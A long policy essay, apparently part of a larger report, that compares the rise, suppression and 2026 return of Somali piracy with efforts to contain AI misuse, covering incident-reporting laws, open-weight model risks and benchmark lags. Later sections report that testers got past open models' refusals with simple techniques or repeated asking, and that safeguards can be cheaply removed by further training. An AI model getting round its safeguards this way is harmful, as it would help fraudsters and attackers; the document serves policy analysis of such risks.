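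The researchers recorded which of nine protective techniques each crew used. Five made pirates more likely to be noticed or confronted: raising the alarm, posting a watchman, keeping an anti-piracy watch, carrying private security and adding lights. The other four made the attack harder: an electric fence, evasive manoeuvres, extra speed and gathering the crew in a safe room. They controlled for the time of day, season, ship type, number of pirates, whether the pirates were armed, and whether the ship was moving.

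Each additional technique of the first kind multiplied the odds of failure by 2.81, and each of the second kind by 2.66. If an attack had a 50 percent chance of failing, one more technique of either kind would raise that to roughly 73 percent. Evasive manoeuvres had by far the largest effect, multiplying the odds by 27, while gathering the crew in a safe room multiplied them by only 1.58.

Some of these differences probably arise because crews use the measures at different stages of an attack. A captain can zigzag only if he has seen the pirates early, and an early sighting helps in many other ways. Crews usually run to the safe room when pirates are about to board, so they use it mostly in attacks that are already going badly.

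In Africa, each additional technique that made pirates more likely to be noticed was associated with lower odds that an attack would fail (odds ratio 0.70), although each technique on its own appeared to help. Shane and colleagues call this pattern paradoxical. (The paper's abstract says the regional difference concerned the techniques that made attacks harder, but the results and discussion both say it concerned those that made pirates more likely to be noticed.) Crews may have added lookouts and alarms where the pirates were most capable. Two earlier studies that Shane and colleagues cite support combining measures. Twyman-Ghoshal and Pierce found that pirates did not board any ship using four or more, and Bryant, Townsley and Leclerc found that keeping watch worked much better alongside at least two other measures.

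This evidence is less useful for Somalia than its size suggests, because more than half of the ships were stationary and many of the pirates were thieves after cash or equipment. The data also cover only attacked ships, so they cannot show how many ships pirates left alone because they saw wire or rifles.

Deterrence seems to have mattered more off Somalia, where attacks fell by about 80 percent between 2011 and 2012 while the share that succeeded stayed the same.

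### The record of the guarded ships

In praising shipowners, Hopkins said that "no ship that carries armed security has been hijacked, ever, to date." War on the Rocks also reports that private security firms never lost a client's ship to hijackers. The claim is credible because a hijacked ship was hard to hide and a failure by armed guards would have been news.

Luck is a poor explanation for why all 30 captures the EU counted in 2011 and 2012 were of unguarded ships. If guards made no difference and a quarter of ships carried them in those years, the chance of this happening is 0.75 to the power of 30, or about 1 in 5,600. If half of the captured vessels were fishing boats and dhows that would never have hired guards, the chance is still only about 1 in 75.

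It is harder to rule out that guarded ships were safer for other reasons. An owner who paid $45,000 for a team of guards had probably also bought wire and drilled the crew. But owners of slow, low tankers had the most reason to hire guards, which would make the guards' record more impressive. Nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the guards without knowing how similar the guarded and unguarded ships were.

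The record also does not show that guards ended piracy. Captures were rare even in 2011, so most unguarded ships also arrived safely. Guards might have protected their clients while pirates captured other ships instead. In that case, total hijackings would fall only once unguarded ships became scarce or pirates could no longer tell which ships had guards. War on the Rocks argues that guards also freed the navies to hunt for pirates more actively. If so, the navies' success in 2012 was partly due to the guards, and dividing the credit between them makes little sense.

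### What changed on land

Pirates also lost support at home. Bueger attributes this partly to the violence, drugs and prostitution they brought to coastal villages. He also thinks meetings between naval officers and village elders, along with new development projects, made these communities feel less neglected. The pirates' claim to be protecting Somali waters became harder to believe.

Puntland was meanwhile building a maritime police force with money from the United Arab Emirates. In December 2012 the force freed 22 sailors from the cargo ship Iceberg 1, which pirates had held since March 2010. Hijackings were already falling when the force began operating, so it cannot explain the start of the decline, but it may have made captured ships more expensive to hold.

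Bueger cites a UN monitoring report that some pirates had moved into other, often illegal, businesses. This shift could be a result of the coalition's measures as much as a separate cause of the decline in hijackings. An investor who expected to lose money on a hijacking had good reason to try smuggling. Villagers may also have tired of pirates faster once the pirates had no ransom money to pay their debts.

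Conditions on land also help explain why some places produced more pirates than others. *Protector's Choice* (Shortland and Varese, 2014) relates differences in piracy along the Somali coast to the protection that criminal businesses received there. *Situational Perspective of Maritime Piracy* (Jiang, 2019) found that fishermen's economic conditions affected the risk of attack off East Africa. A regression that leaves out such conditions may attribute a change in piracy to a naval measure when conditions on land caused it.

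Reducing piracy may also have moved violence ashore. *Piracy Deterrence and Violence Displacement in Somalia* (Blemings and DeAngelo, 2021) uses wind speeds at sea as a natural experiment, since wind can stop pirates from launching regardless of Somali politics. It estimates that one fewer pirate attack increased conflict on land by 18 to 30 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain because rough seas also interrupt fishing and coastal trade, which could itself cause conflict. If the estimate is even partly right, counts of attacks on ships overstate how much the campaign reduced violence.

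The evidence suggests that ship protection was the main reason attacks fell in 2012, and that patrols were important in the Gulf of Aden and probably also helped crews who could hold out. It doesn't show whether ship protection would have worked without warships nearby, because there is no year without warships to compare.

### What comparable evidence on AI misuse would need

Researchers could debate what ended the hijackings because others had recorded the attacks. The International Maritime Bureau has run a piracy reporting centre in Kuala Lumpur since 1992, and the EU naval force and the American agency kept their own records. Reporting to the Bureau was voluntary, and many attacks went unrecorded. But captains had a reason to call, since a warship might come, and they reported failed attacks as well as successful ones.

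The provider of a hosted AI model can see attempts too, and in far more detail, but its count depends on its own filter. Suppose 2,000 offenders use a service every month and the provider improves its filter to catch 90 percent of them instead of 45 percent. Bans rise from 900 to 1,800, and the public may conclude that misuse has doubled. A provider could correct for this by running the old filter alongside the new one for a few months and publishing both counts.

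Other gaps are harder to close. Nobody counts attempts on open-weight models, so a fall in bans at one company could mean that offenders had stopped or that they had switched to an open-weight model. Researchers would therefore need counts of crimes such as frauds and break-ins, whichever tool the offender used. They would also need the number of people using each model, as Townsley and colleagues needed shipping traffic, and the date of every change to the safeguards. Companies often introduce new safeguards with a more capable model, and the effects of the two would be as hard to separate as those of measures that began together in 2009.

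Townsley and colleagues had hundreds of attacks to analyze. But if a kind of AI misuse, such as an attempt to build a biological weapon, comes to light only once in several years, researchers could not tell from a trend line whether a safeguard reduced it. They would have to study earlier steps, such as refused requests or DNA orders that a company turned down.

Unlike the navies, AI providers could introduce a new safeguard for a randomly chosen half of their accounts and compare the two groups after a month. This would remove most doubts about timing and about who chooses protection. Leaving half the accounts without a safeguard would be hard to justify if it guarded against weapons work, but might be acceptable if it guarded against spam. The test would still miss anyone who left for another service.

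### What the new reporting laws will count

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

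The law recognises four kinds of incident. Misuse mainly falls under one of them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control. The other three kinds are theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

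No Somali hijacking would have met those thresholds. All the ransoms paid between 2005 and 2012 together came to less than half a billion dollars. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was large enough, but it might not qualify either, because people appear to have directed the only step known to have involved AI. The law is meant to warn the state of catastrophes, not to measure misuse. It mostly excludes failed attempts, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn of an incident that it would have to report.

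The public will see little of what developers do report. People cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary with anonymised totals (text of the law on Counsel Stack). *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. A low total in the first summary could therefore mean few incidents, a high reporting threshold or poor reporting.

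New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. While the bill awaited the governor's signature, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) described it as similar to California's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The 72-hour deadline would help officials respond to an emergency but does little for researchers, who could wait a year for complete figures. Researchers would gain more from a lower revenue threshold.

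Companies have reasons to resist a lower threshold for mandatory reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between continuous information sharing, which lets all companies learn; reporting to an authority after an event that meets a set definition; and responding to an incident while it is happening. The Forum wants companies to share near-misses voluntarily, because broad reporting duties could overwhelm officials with minor cases, and companies might share less if doing so exposed them to regulators. The Forum's members have an interest in avoiding a broader duty because they would have to comply with it, but the second concern in particular is reasonable.

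Somali piracy was simpler to report than AI misuse. One call to the British office in Dubai could bring a warship, warn other ships and add the attack to the record. If AI companies keep near-misses in private channels, outsiders won't have records of failed attempts like those that made studies of piracy possible.

Aviation, which the Forum mentions as a model, offers a way to have both. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report near-misses confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details and makes the reports available to researchers. An independent body could collect monthly counts of banned accounts from AI providers in the same way, sorted by type of abuse, with a note whenever a provider changed its filters.

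## The return of Somali piracy

Members of the coalition cut back one after another between 2016 and 2023, though the coalition never formally disbanded. Each had a good reason, because pirates were capturing almost nothing.

### How the effort wound down

NATO ended Operation Ocean Shield in December 2016. Pirates captured a ship the following March, then captured no more until late 2023. RUSI's *Piracy is Back in the Horn of Africa*, a commentary from early 2024, counts only 13 attacks between 2016 and 2022. The EU's Operation Atalanta had patrolled alongside NATO since 2009, so nobody replaced the NATO ships, although the commentary describes Atalanta as NATO's successor. Atalanta stayed on at a lower level of alert, and Puntland's maritime police shifted from counter-piracy to general security work.

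The Security Council repeatedly renewed its permission for foreign forces to pursue pirates in Somali waters. The last renewal, in December 2021, was for only three months, and the permission lapsed in March 2022. Roy (2026), in *Piracy's Resurgence in 2023*, writes that piracy returned immediately afterwards, but about twenty months passed before the next hijacking. The lapse probably mattered more once pirates had seized a ship, because foreign navies again needed Somali consent to follow them into Somali waters.

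Shipping associations dropped their high-risk area at the start of 2023.

Navies also had more urgent work. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, NATO turned back to defending its own territory. In November 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea, and navies sent warships to protect shipping there. In 2026 the war with Iran occupied American forces. That August, Bloomberg's *Piracy Observer Says Somali Incidents Rising as Navies Stretched* (2026) described the navies as stretched thin by two regional conflicts.

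These dates do not prove that the withdrawals brought the pirates back. NATO had left almost seven years before the pirates returned, and conditions ashore had worsened since. Somalia had suffered five years of drought, and illegal fishing was costing its economy as much as $300 million a year. In June 2023, fighting between armed factions in Puntland's capital killed 36 people. RUSI thinks this disorder gave pirates cover.

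### The first captures, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023 pirates seized the Al-Meraj 1, an Iranian fishing vessel, and took it to the Puntland coast. In mid-December they captured the Ruen, a Maltese-flagged merchant ship, which they seem to have used as a very large mothership. Indian forces retook it in March 2024 and captured 35 pirates. India's navy had also intercepted the Lila Norfolk, which pirates boarded that January.

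RUSI noted that none of these attacks had earned a ransom. Then, in March 2024, pirates seized the Abdullah, a Bangladeshi ship carrying coal from Mozambique to the United Arab Emirates. They released it and its 23 crew after 32 days for a reported $5 million. At the rates of the peak years, the investors' share would pay for 50 more expeditions.

Somali piracy did not surge at first. According to MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026), the International Maritime Bureau counted eight incidents off Somalia in 2024 and five in 2025.

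In November 2025 pirates went after three tankers within a few days. The Stolt Sagaland was more than 300 nautical miles from the coast when its guards drove them off. Pirates armed with rocket-propelled grenades boarded the Hellas Aphrodite, which had no guards, but the crew shut themselves in the citadel and kept control of the ship until a Spanish warship arrived the next day. The Al Thumama, a gas tanker, outran a suspicious boat. *As Somali pirates make a comeback, collaboration is key*, from the Institute for Security Studies, concluded that the attacks did not signal a broader resurgence and confirmed the value of the established measures.

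### The hijackings of 2026

Less than six months later, pirates captured three merchant ships in twelve days. By late August they had taken six, according to ABC News' *Somali pirates hijack oil tanker off Yemen in latest attack* (2026). The outcomes below come mostly from *UPDATE ON THE PIRACY INCIDENTS OFF THE NORTHERN COAST OF SOMALIA*, which the EU force EUNAVFOR published in October.

| Ship | Captured | Outcome |
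|---|---|---|
| Honour 25, tanker | 21 April | Puntland police stormed it on 29 September; five of the crew died |
| Sward, cargo ship | 26 April | Pirates left on 11 September, reportedly after a ransom |
| Eureka, tanker | 2 May | Pirates ran it aground and left on 29 September |
| Asana, tanker | 17 July | Still in pirate hands at the end of November |
| Lutuf, cargo ship | 17 August | Turkish-led forces apparently freed it by late September |
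| Sibu 1, tanker | 20 August | Puntland police freed it on 25 September |

The pirates worked much as they had in 2011. They took a fishing boat, the Alkhary 2, around 20 April and captured the Honour 25 the next day. Another group seized a dhow on 25 April, used it three days later in a failed attack on a merchant ship, and abandoned it when supplies ran short. Pirates also held ships for about as long as they had at the height of the crisis, when the average was 158 days. They held the Sward for 138 days, the Eureka for 150 and the Honour 25 for 161.

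Officials disagree about how the five men on the Honour 25 died. Puntland's government said the pirates had killed them before the rescue, according to Reuters' *Somali pirates kill 5 crew members before tanker rescue, state authorities say* (2026). EUNAVFOR, also citing official sources, lists the deaths as a result of the operation and reports that the captain asked that day for medical help for men wounded after it. If the EU's version is right, the rescue led to crew deaths, the danger that had made navies reluctant to storm captured ships in 2011.

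Other cases involved negotiation. Puntland officials said somebody paid a ransom for the Sward, but EUNAVFOR reports only that the pirates abandoned it. Eight Egyptians from the Eureka were freed after their foreign minister held talks with Somali and Yemeni officials, according to The National's *Eight Egyptians held captive by pirates off Somalia freed after months-long ordeal* (2026).

Somali piracy is still small compared with 2011. Pirates held 44 seafarers in July 2026, according to Schuler's *IMO Chief Urges Immediate Release of 44 Seafarers Held by Somali Pirates* (2026), compared with 736 in January 2011. Xinhua's *Int'l maritime body urges vigilance amid resurgence of Somalia piracy* (2026) gives the Bureau's figures for January to September, when Somali pirates carried out eight hijackings and took 94 percent of all seafarers seized as hostages worldwide. Piracy was so rare elsewhere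 that the world total of 51 incidents was the lowest since 1992.

Pirate attacks now seem to succeed more often. Garowe Online's *Somali pirates briefly seize vessel in Gulf of Aden* (2026) cites the International Maritime Organization's count of at least 15 attacks by mid-September. Together with the Bureau's count of eight hijackings, that suggests about half of attacks succeed, compared with 14 percent in 2011. The two bodies count differently, and captains may report fewer failed approaches than they did in 2011, so the true rate may well be lower.

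Both counts probably miss many small boats. MarineLink's *Somali Pirates Hijack Iranian Dhow, Marking Fourth Off Somalia in 2026* (2026) explains that many Iranian dhows in the area fish without regulation and switch off their tracking equipment. Owners reportedly paid $40,000 to free two of these dhows, too little to attract much attention. The fourth confirmed capture was the Azini, which twelve pirates seized on 29 October with 21 fishermen and two Somali security guards aboard. India's navy freed it on 2 November after a 48-hour operation.

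### Bueger's warning

In work published in 2015, Bueger predicted that success would weaken the campaign. Governments would cut naval spending once attacks fell, shipowners would follow the protection guide less closely and dismiss their expensive guards, and donors would give less to the UN programmes. Somalia would still have its long coast, and piracy skills would still be widespread. He concluded that piracy might return unless governments used the quiet years to build lasting institutions.

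He was right about the navies, though piracy took longer to return than his argument implied. He was also right about the skills, since a man who first boarded a ship at 20 in 2010 was only 36 in 2026. It is less clear how many owners gave up guards and wire. RUSI judged in early 2024 that companies had kept most of their protections, while Lefevre (2026), in *Somali Pirates Are Back*, thinks they had come to see the threat as manageable.

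Bueger had not foreseen that other crimes might help limit piracy. Many pirate leaders had moved into smuggling, and Lefevre conjectures that some may be returning to piracy if the war with Iran has disrupted their smuggling routes. Puntland's security ministry offers a different conjecture, blaming unnamed forces beyond its control.

The return of piracy also bears on a dispute about how to end it. Jakobsen and Henningsen argue that the coalition succeeded without rebuilding the Somali state. Roy accepts that attacks fell but argues that the gains were never secure, because the pirate networks survived and coastal communities still had their grievances. Both can be right if force stops hijackings only while someone keeps applying it. Roy also notes that Somaliland, which had a coastguard, working courts and clan elders opposed to piracy, never became a pirate base. Somaliland differs from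 Puntland in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that government ashore matters.

### Whether the old measures still work

ISS Africa was wrong about a broader resurgence. Its other judgement, that established measures still worked, stands up better.

On 10 September 2026 six armed men boarded the tanker Glamour off Yemen. The crew stopped the ship, shut down its systems and went into the citadel. A Japanese warship approached, its helicopters circled, and the pirates left. On 28 November six men boarded the container ship Marsa Virgo in the Gulf of Aden. That crew also went into the citadel, and the pirates left. The authorities have not explained why they left (Schuler, 2026, *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe*), so the second case is weaker evidence than the first.

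Pirates captured no ship with armed guards in the peak years, but in 2026 they captured the Lutuf with two Serbian security guards aboard and the Azini with two Somali guards. It is not clear that the guards on the Lutuf were armed, and neither vessel had the usual team of four. The Azini's two guards faced twelve pirates. These cases suggest that two guards offer poor protection, but they are little evidence about a full team like the one that saved the Stolt Sagaland.

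The captured merchant ships were not typical of world shipping. The Honour 25 was a small tanker registered in Palau. The Lutuf flew Cameroon's flag, the Asana Tanzania's and the Sibu 1 Eritrea's. The US Treasury had sanctioned the Sibu 1 in 2025 as an alleged part of Iran's "shadow fleet", tankers that carry oil in breach of American sanctions. The owner of such a ship has little wish to report its position to a European navy every day, and a London underwriter is unlikely to be checking whether it has razor wire. There is little public information about how well the six ships were protected, but they probably belonged to the part of the industry that had always been hard to reach through the guide and the insurers.

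The old measures therefore seem to work for owners who use them, provided a warship can come. The Hellas Aphrodite's crew waited one day for help, but with fewer warships in the area, another crew might run out of supplies before help arrives.

### Who could replace the coalition

Lefevre argues that nobody can rebuild the coalition of 2011 because NATO is occupied with Europe, the United States is occupied with Asia and the Gulf, and European navies have no ships to spare. He estimates that the old naval operations cost $1 billion to $2 billion a year at their height.

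He proposes that states in the region take the lead. Somalia and Puntland would police their coast with help from India, Oman, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Seychelles and Djibouti. Outside navies would supply what these states lack, such as patrol aircraft, satellite images and boarding teams, and the parties would have to agree in advance on where to try suspects. Shipowners would treat the protection guide as a minimum, and donors would pay for better government and drought relief ashore.

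Much of what happened in 2026 resembled this plan, although nobody had organised it. Puntland's police freed two tankers, and India's navy freed a dhow. After pirates captured the Honour 25, a Japanese aircraft found it and Atalanta's ships reached it four days later, but they could only watch because it was already in Somali waters, according to The Maritime Executive's *Somali Forces Free Second Tanker Held by Pirates for Five Months*. Puntland had authority over the case but took five months to act.

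The arrangement was also weak at bringing captured pirates to trial. EUNAVFOR reports up to 21 arrests on the Sibu 1, but The Maritime Executive cites unconfirmed reports that at least 19 pirates escaped from a convoy taking them to Mogadishu. If that is true, the rescue freed the crew but left almost all of the arrested pirates at large.

Regional politics may be a greater obstacle than a shortage of boats. ABC News' *Armed men hijack UAE-owned cargo ship off Somali coast heightening tensions* (2026) reports that Somalia's federal government fell out with the United Arab Emirates in November 2026 and ordered the Emirati ambassador to leave. The UAE is one of Lefevre's proposed partners and a funder of Puntland's maritime police. In August, unidentified aircraft had struck near the coastal town of Garacad, and Puntland complained that they had hit fishing boats. Foreign airstrikes that destroy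 fishing boats could revive the pirates' old claim to be defending Somali waters.

ISS Africa is more confident than Lefevre in the existing institutions, noting that SHADE and the Djibouti Code of Conduct, an agreement among states in the region to cooperate against piracy, still function. Lefevre also wants to keep them, so the disagreement is mainly about how much they can do with fewer warships. The events of 2026 favour Lefevre's view, because the meetings and reporting centres survived but had not brought the Asana's crew home four months after its capture.

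### Who would keep paying to contain AI misuse

Governments could stop paying for patrols and notice no loss for years. After a quiet period, the people who pay to contain AI misuse would also be tempted to stop.

Providers of hosted models pay for filters and abuse analysts out of their revenue. In a quiet year, a finance director may see analysts who find little and filters that annoy honest customers. When attacks stopped, the navies could not tell whether pirates had given up or were waiting for them to leave, but a provider can count refused requests and show that offenders are still trying, at least on its own service.

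Cyber insurers might also relax their requirements when claims are low, because an insurer that stops requiring tested backups may win clients from one that still does. Hospitals and water companies that cannot afford good security would depend on government money, which the companies behind the August 2026 letter requested without naming a sum. Even if a generous grant buys a hospital new machines, they will be out of date again in a few years if there is no money for a technician.

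DNA screening would be the hardest to sustain. A company could check every order for a decade without meeting one would-be attacker, while a competitor that skipped the checks sold more cheaply. Its managers would also have no wave of past attacks to remember. A legal duty to screen would probably last longer than voluntary screening, because it puts the same cost on every company and continues until somebody repeals it. The Security Council's permission, by contrast, ended once members stopped renewing it.

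The guide, the reporting centres and the Mercury chat service were the cheapest parts of the Somali campaign, and they lasted best. The warships were expensive, and nobody could bring them back quickly. AI companies could likewise maintain a channel for warning one another at little cost, even through quiet years.

A lapse would also do more damage with AI than it did at sea. Pirates returned in 2026 with the same ladders, skiffs and stolen dhows, so the 2011 advice still covered most of what a crew needed to know. A fraudster who returned after three years would have far better AI models than before, and a provider that had only kept its old filters running would be badly prepared. Containing AI misuse therefore requires developing new defences as well as maintaining old ones.

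Pirate skills also fade as the men who have them grow old or find other work, but an open-weight model keeps its abilities, and newcomers can use a copy as easily as the first offenders did. How much this matters depends on the harm. An old model's knowledge of software flaws loses value as owners repair them, so a network whose owner keeps updating it becomes safer from that model each year. Human bodies do not get such updates, so a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus could still do so ten years later. The trial of mid-2025 models gave no reason to expect this of them, but if a later open-weight model could do it, somebody would have to pay for DNA screening for as long as copies existed.

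## Which conditions at sea are missing for AI models

The coalition benefited from conditions it did not create. Ships bound for Suez from the Indian Ocean had to pass through the Gulf of Aden, rough seas kept small boats ashore for part of the year, and a captured tanker was too big to hide. Several counter-piracy measures relied on these conditions, and similar measures for AI models may fail where no comparable condition exists.

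### Five facts about the sea

At least 20,000 ships passed through the Gulf of Aden each year, or about 55 a day. At 12 knots, a ship takes about 41 hours to travel through the transit corridor. Even if every ship had used the corridor, fewer than a hundred would have been in it at any moment, few enough for the staff of one headquarters to track.

Requests to a hosted model pass through an even narrower point than ships do, the provider's servers, but people can run an open-weight model without sending anything to its developer. Airbnb handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts through Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It runs customised copies of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States and has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. Running its own copies protects guests' privacy, but Alibaba would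 know just as little about a copy run by a fraudster.

Pirates also had to cross open water in small boats, where lookouts and aircraft could spot their ladders and fuel barrels. An AI provider has a similar chance to spot misuse when a user sends a request. But someone who runs an open-weight model on his own machine gives no sign of misuse until he contacts a victim.

An offender who uses the largest open models is still a little exposed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the size of one leading Chinese release as 320 billion parameters, which take up about 160 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Few people own a computer that can run such a model, so many offenders would have to rent one from a company that can keep records. This exposure does not last, because models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best ones within a year or less, according to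 a 2025 finding in *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI.

Somali piracy was seasonal, because the south-west monsoon makes the open ocean too rough for skiffs from roughly June to September. The monsoon never stopped piracy across the whole region, and three of the six merchant ships that pirates captured in 2026 were taken in July and August. But defenders knew when attacks would increase, and in 2009 the shipping associations published a new edition of their guide before the seas calmed.

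For part of each year, rough monsoon seas kept many Somali pirate skiffs ashore, where they could do no harm. AI misuse has no such off-season, whichever kind of model the attacker uses. The nearest equivalent is the gap between releases of strong open models, but attackers can keep using the old model in the meantime.

Pirates had to keep a hijacked ship at anchor for months, a constraint that someone who steals a copy of an AI model's files does not face. Bueger notes that pirates also needed roads or villages near the anchorage to bring supplies. Someone making a biological weapon faces constraints more like the pirates', because they may need to spend months in a laboratory, ordering materials from suppliers who may notice.

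Finally, the coalition knew who the pirates' targets were. A large merchant ship has a flag state, an owner and usually several insurers, and it keeps the same identification number when its name or flag changes. No comparable register lists the people harmed by AI misuse, and most of them are not customers of the companies that host the models.

AI models also have no equivalent of a ship's hull number. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report with the House's select committee on China that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

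### Why nobody can recall a released model

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy the files and run them with free software. Deleting the original page stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies. If the developer publishes a safer version, honest users may switch, but an offender can keep the old one. A web browser can update itself because it regularly connects to its maker's servers, but a weights file has no such connection.

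*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, automatic filters and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, so a developer cannot apply them to copies on other people's computers. The developer can still train the model before release to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this easily by training it further on examples in which it complies. For GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), the House committees estimated that removing the safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars of computing.

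Sharing weights with a limited group can end the same way. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer prevent misuse of that model. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking tests and spent only two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners before releasing the weights. The licence lets anyone change and redistribute the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their models that are best at breaking into systems, and can withdraw that access later.

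### How far behind the open models are

If open-weight models were years behind the best closed ones, their irreversibility would matter less. The lag is a matter of months.

| Measured by | Open models tested | Kind of test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Releases of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
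| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best releases since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report a faster catch-up in building exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to break in. Their employer, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. The researchers found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched by mid-August, also had strong abilities of this kind.

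Building an exploit is only one part of an intrusion, however. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it trailed the leading closed models. AISI likewise found GLM-5.2 further behind on whole networks than on short tasks. A skilled intruder who only wants an exploit may therefore get what he needs from an open model sooner than a novice who wants the model to run the whole attack.

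All these figures are rough. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of public and private tests, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. It also notes that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software faults can make the models look worse than they are. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimated open models.

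Open models can also be cheap enough to make up for some of their weakness. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far into the network, but an offender trying thousands of poorly defended targets may not mind.

Safeguards on these models are weak even before anyone removes them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when these models look unsafe, but AISI, which sells nothing, found similar weaknesses in earlier releases. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

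### The House report and the case for open release

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They requested documents from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open-weight model competes with them on both price and performance.

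DoorDash told the investigators that it had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and had used 25 families of them, spending at least $5,000 on each. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid the developers anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common the models are.

The chairs mainly worry about dependence. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which small American telephone companies kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairs expect removing the models to take years and cost billions too. They also note that some new licences already make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered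 restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Ending this dependence would do little to reduce misuse. The chairs want an American open-weight alternative. A bill that Congress advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A good American model would let Airbnb stop using Qwen, but a ransomware gang could also download it and strip its safeguards in the same way.

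The report includes one recent case of misuse. Over a few days in late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the chairs cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded with other software. Either way, a ban on Chinese models in American companies would not have helped the banks.

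Open release also has benefits, and AISI lists several although its job is to measure the risks. An organisation can run an open model privately, so a hospital need not send patients' records to an AI company. The developer cannot change or withdraw a model the hospital relies on. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, which some safety work requires. Open models also help defenders who were not chosen for early access to AI companies' best hacking models.

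The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

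Delangue's example is a good reason for defenders to use GLM-5.2 now that it exists, but a weaker reason to release a more dangerous successor, because a hosted model with identity checks could give defenders the same help. But the provider, often a foreign company, would then decide who counts as a defender.

### Points of control that piracy never had

Anyone with $30,000 and access to a friendly stretch of coast could become a pirate. Training a leading AI model takes scarce specialists, thousands of advanced chips and far more money, so only a few companies can do it. The Chinese open models discussed here come from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and a few others, whose addresses are public. China's government is the one that could require these companies to test a model's dangerous abilities before publishing the weights.

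The United States does not do this for its own developers either. A voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of some closed models for cyber risk but, according to The Next Web, leaves out open ones. If so, the reviews omit the models whose developers, unlike providers of closed models, could not correct a mistake after release.

Distribution is another point of control, because most people get open models from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face and, in China, Alibaba's ModelScope. These sites can take a model down, ask users to identify themselves, or remove versions advertised as having no safeguards. This would stop some casual offenders, but a determined one can get a copy through file-sharing networks, so removal works best in the first hours, when few copies exist. The coalition had no comparable point of control, because Somali fishermen already owned boats and the pirates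 could make ladders themselves.

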